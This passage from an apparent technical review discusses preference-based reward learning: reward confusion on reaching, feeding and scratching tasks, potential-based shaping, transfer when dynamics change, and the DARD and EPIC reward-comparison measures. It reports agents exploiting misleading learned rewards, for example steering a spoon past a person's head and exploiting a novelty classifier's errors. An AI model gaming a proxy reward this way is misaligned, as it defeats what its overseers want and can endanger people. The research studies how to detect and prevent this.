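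Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. The network could have computed this from its existing inputs, but apparently didn't learn to. Next-state prediction might not teach it to either, unless a scratch visibly changes what happens next.

### Cues that only correlate with what people want

The scratching task also illustrates causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that correlate with the right answer in its training data but do not determine it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning. In a related case from the video game CoinRun, an agent can confuse collecting a coin with running to the right if the coin is always on the right.

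Tien and colleagues studied reward confusion on three simulated tasks. They made clips by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label every pair without error. They then trained agents on the reward learned from these labels. The last column compares each agent's total learned reward with that of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward of the two agents |
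|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 against 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 against 124 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% | 16.6 against 10.3 |

The agents failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they optimized it poorly. In all three tasks, the learned reward is higher for the failing agent than for the successful one. Accuracy on new pairs can be high despite this error, because those pairs come from the same kinds of clips as the training data, while the agent later does things that none of the clips contain.

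In the feeding task, nearly all the clips show the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. Rewards of −y and −|y| agree on almost all of the data. But if the spoon is three units behind the mouth, y is −3, so −y gives a reward of +3 and −|y| gives −3. The network learned a reward close to −y, and the robot tried to move the spoon past the person's head.

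In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing inputs that had no role in the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing such inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the true reward uses the misleading input.

Agents performed far worse when the teacher chose with Bradley-Terry noise than when its labels were perfect, even though fewer than 3% of the noisy labels were wrong and accuracy on new pairs was at least as high. Hiding relevant inputs also hurt performance. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network could no longer observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time.

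The researchers selected these tasks because they show the problem. By contrast, on a running task whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward ranked the two agents correctly once it was trained on enough comparisons. Reward confusion is therefore a serious risk for some tasks, but not an inevitable result of learning from preferences.

### Whether prediction weakens or strengthens false cues

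Tien and colleagues did not test a predictive loss, but their examples suggest when one would help. In the reaching task, it could easily do harm, because the arm's next position depends on its current angles and speeds, the same inputs that misled the reward network. A next-state prediction loss trains the features to keep these inputs, but the experiment shows that removing them helps.

In the feeding task, prediction would probably make little difference. Even if a perfect world model predicts that the spoon will end up behind the head, −y and −|y| still fit the labels equally well. Training on unlabelled transitions might produce features that distinguish the two sides of the head, which would make a later correction easier, but the correction would still require a comparison that shows the spoon on the wrong side.

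Prediction looks most promising when the true cause is a complicated combination of inputs that also affects what happens next. If tilting the spoon in a certain way spills the food, a network that has learned to predict the spill may already have a feature for it. Training on preference labels then only has to attach a low reward to that feature, rather than learn the combination from scratch. This is the best argument for dynamics-aware rewards as a defence against false cues, but it applies only when the cause has a consequence the network can observe.

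Some evidence comes from driving experiments by Kazantzidis and colleagues, in which the reward network took a world model's internal state as input and still seemed to rely on colour. Training a world model to represent images encourages it to keep colour information, whether or not colour matters to the driver.

Asking new questions as the agent learns, as PEBBLE and REED do, should help because the agent's own behaviour exposes the mistake. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten new trajectories from the current agent, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward. The problem remained after 50 rounds. But they started with a reward network already trained on the misleading clips, which may be harder to correct than one trained on varied questions from the start.

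They also tried penalising the agent for leaving the familiar data, using a classifier to detect unfamiliar behaviour. This made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the classifier's errors too.

Adding REED's loss to these three tasks would be a useful test, and Tien and colleagues have released the data and code. The test should measure the trained agent's success rather than accuracy on new pairs. Training with and without the misleading inputs would show whether prediction makes the network rely on them more.

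### Rewards that contain the old dynamics

A reward can also be correct in the environment where it was learned and wrong elsewhere. The reason is easiest to see through potential-based shaping, a standard way to make rewards more informative without changing the best behaviour. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

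where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the current one. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for those at the ends. What remains depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, provided that Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and γ be 1. A step towards the goal then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. These rewards equal the advantages because Φ is V* here, and shaping with V* as the potential turns rewards into advantages.

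Shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics, but only if the reward function can take the next state into account. The reward networks in REED and Hindsight PRIOR receive only the current state and action. Suppose such a network has learned to give a reward of 0 for pressing "left" in the corridor and −2 for pressing "right", because "left" used to lead to the goal. If someone then swaps the two controls, an agent three steps from the goal will keep pressing "left" and move further away, because this gives a return of 0, while reaching the goal gives −6. A reward that depended on the actual next state would still favour the goal, and so would the original reward of −1 per step.

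The same problem affects the earlier example of an action that topples the robot one time in five. An average over next states fully summarizes the outcome only while the dynamics stay the same. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot falls half the time, the correct average reward drops from −0.2 to −0.5, but the network still outputs −0.2.

Skalse and colleagues show that if the data reveals only the average reward over next states, and the transition probabilities for some state and action then change, the new average reward there could be any number. For example, an action that leads to A or B with equal probability has an average reward of 0 whether the rewards for A and B are (0, 0), (10, −10) or (−10, 10). If A's probability rises to 90%, the three averages become 0, 8 and −8.

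Preference labels avoid this in principle, because a clip shows which outcome occurred. Skalse and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward of every transition that can happen, given unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and clips of different lengths. For example, comparing one transition with an empty clip would reveal its reward as log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that the transition is preferred. Comparisons of whole episodes reveal less, because shaping does not change the differences in return between episodes if all starting states have the same potential.

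Neither result covers transitions that were impossible during training. If a locked door is later opened, the learned reward for walking through it depends entirely on how the network generalises. Giving the network only states and actions removes this ambiguity, but only by assuming that the next state has no separate effect on the reward. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong after the dynamics change.

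Transition knowledge could make transfer easier if the method kept it separate from the reward. One model would predict the next state, and a reward function would score the predicted outcome. If the robot or its surroundings changed, researchers could retrain the predictor on new unlabelled transitions and leave the reward function unchanged. REED lacks this separation because its reward layer takes in features that combine the state, the action and their expected consequences. Retraining those features on new dynamics would change the reward layer's inputs without new labels to keep the layer consistent with them.

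Evidence on transfer is limited. Knox and colleagues tested rewards learned from their human delivery data on 100 other grids with different layouts but the same underlying reward. They found no statistically significant difference between the regret and summed-reward models. Their test did not cover neural reward networks trained on next-state prediction. REED's reuse test did, but the new agents had the same body and simulator.

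### Comparing rewards on possible transitions

Comparing reward functions directly could reveal some of these faults before anyone trains an agent. The comparison must ignore differences due to shaping, because these do not affect which behaviour is best. An earlier measure, EPIC, does this by averaging rewards over random pairs of states. Some of these pairs are transitions that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room, and a learned reward can have almost any value on them.

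Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, use a transition model to avoid most such cases. Their measure, DARD, first transforms each reward function into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where A is a random action and the model draws S′ as a successor of s and S″ as a successor of s′. Any potential cancels out of this expression. DARD then converts the correlation between the two transformed rewards into a distance, using the same formula as the StateFactory experiments, so 0 means perfect agreement.

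On a simulated reaching task, one reward network learned from numerical rewards and another from simulated preferences. Agents trained on them earned returns of 82 and 33 respectively. DARD ranked the two networks correctly, with distances from the true reward of 0.050 and 0.064, while EPIC reversed the order with 0.182 and 0.165. DARD's results were nearly the same with a learned transition model as with the simulator. But the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 is small for such a large difference in performance, so DARD is better suited to ranking rewards than to predicting how well an agent will do.

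DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, which is common in robot tasks with short time steps. It needs a known reward for comparison, so it is mainly useful in simulation. It also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, so a reward that is accurate only under the training dynamics can get a good score. EPIC might detect this problem because it includes impossible transitions in its comparison.

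Researchers could instead test whether a reward transfers by calculating DARD with a transition model of the new environment. For a simulated walker, they could make the body heavier or swap some of its controls, then compare REED with an ordinary reward network and a reward that scores predicted next states. Training agents on the same frozen rewards would show whether the DARD distances predict which reward still works.
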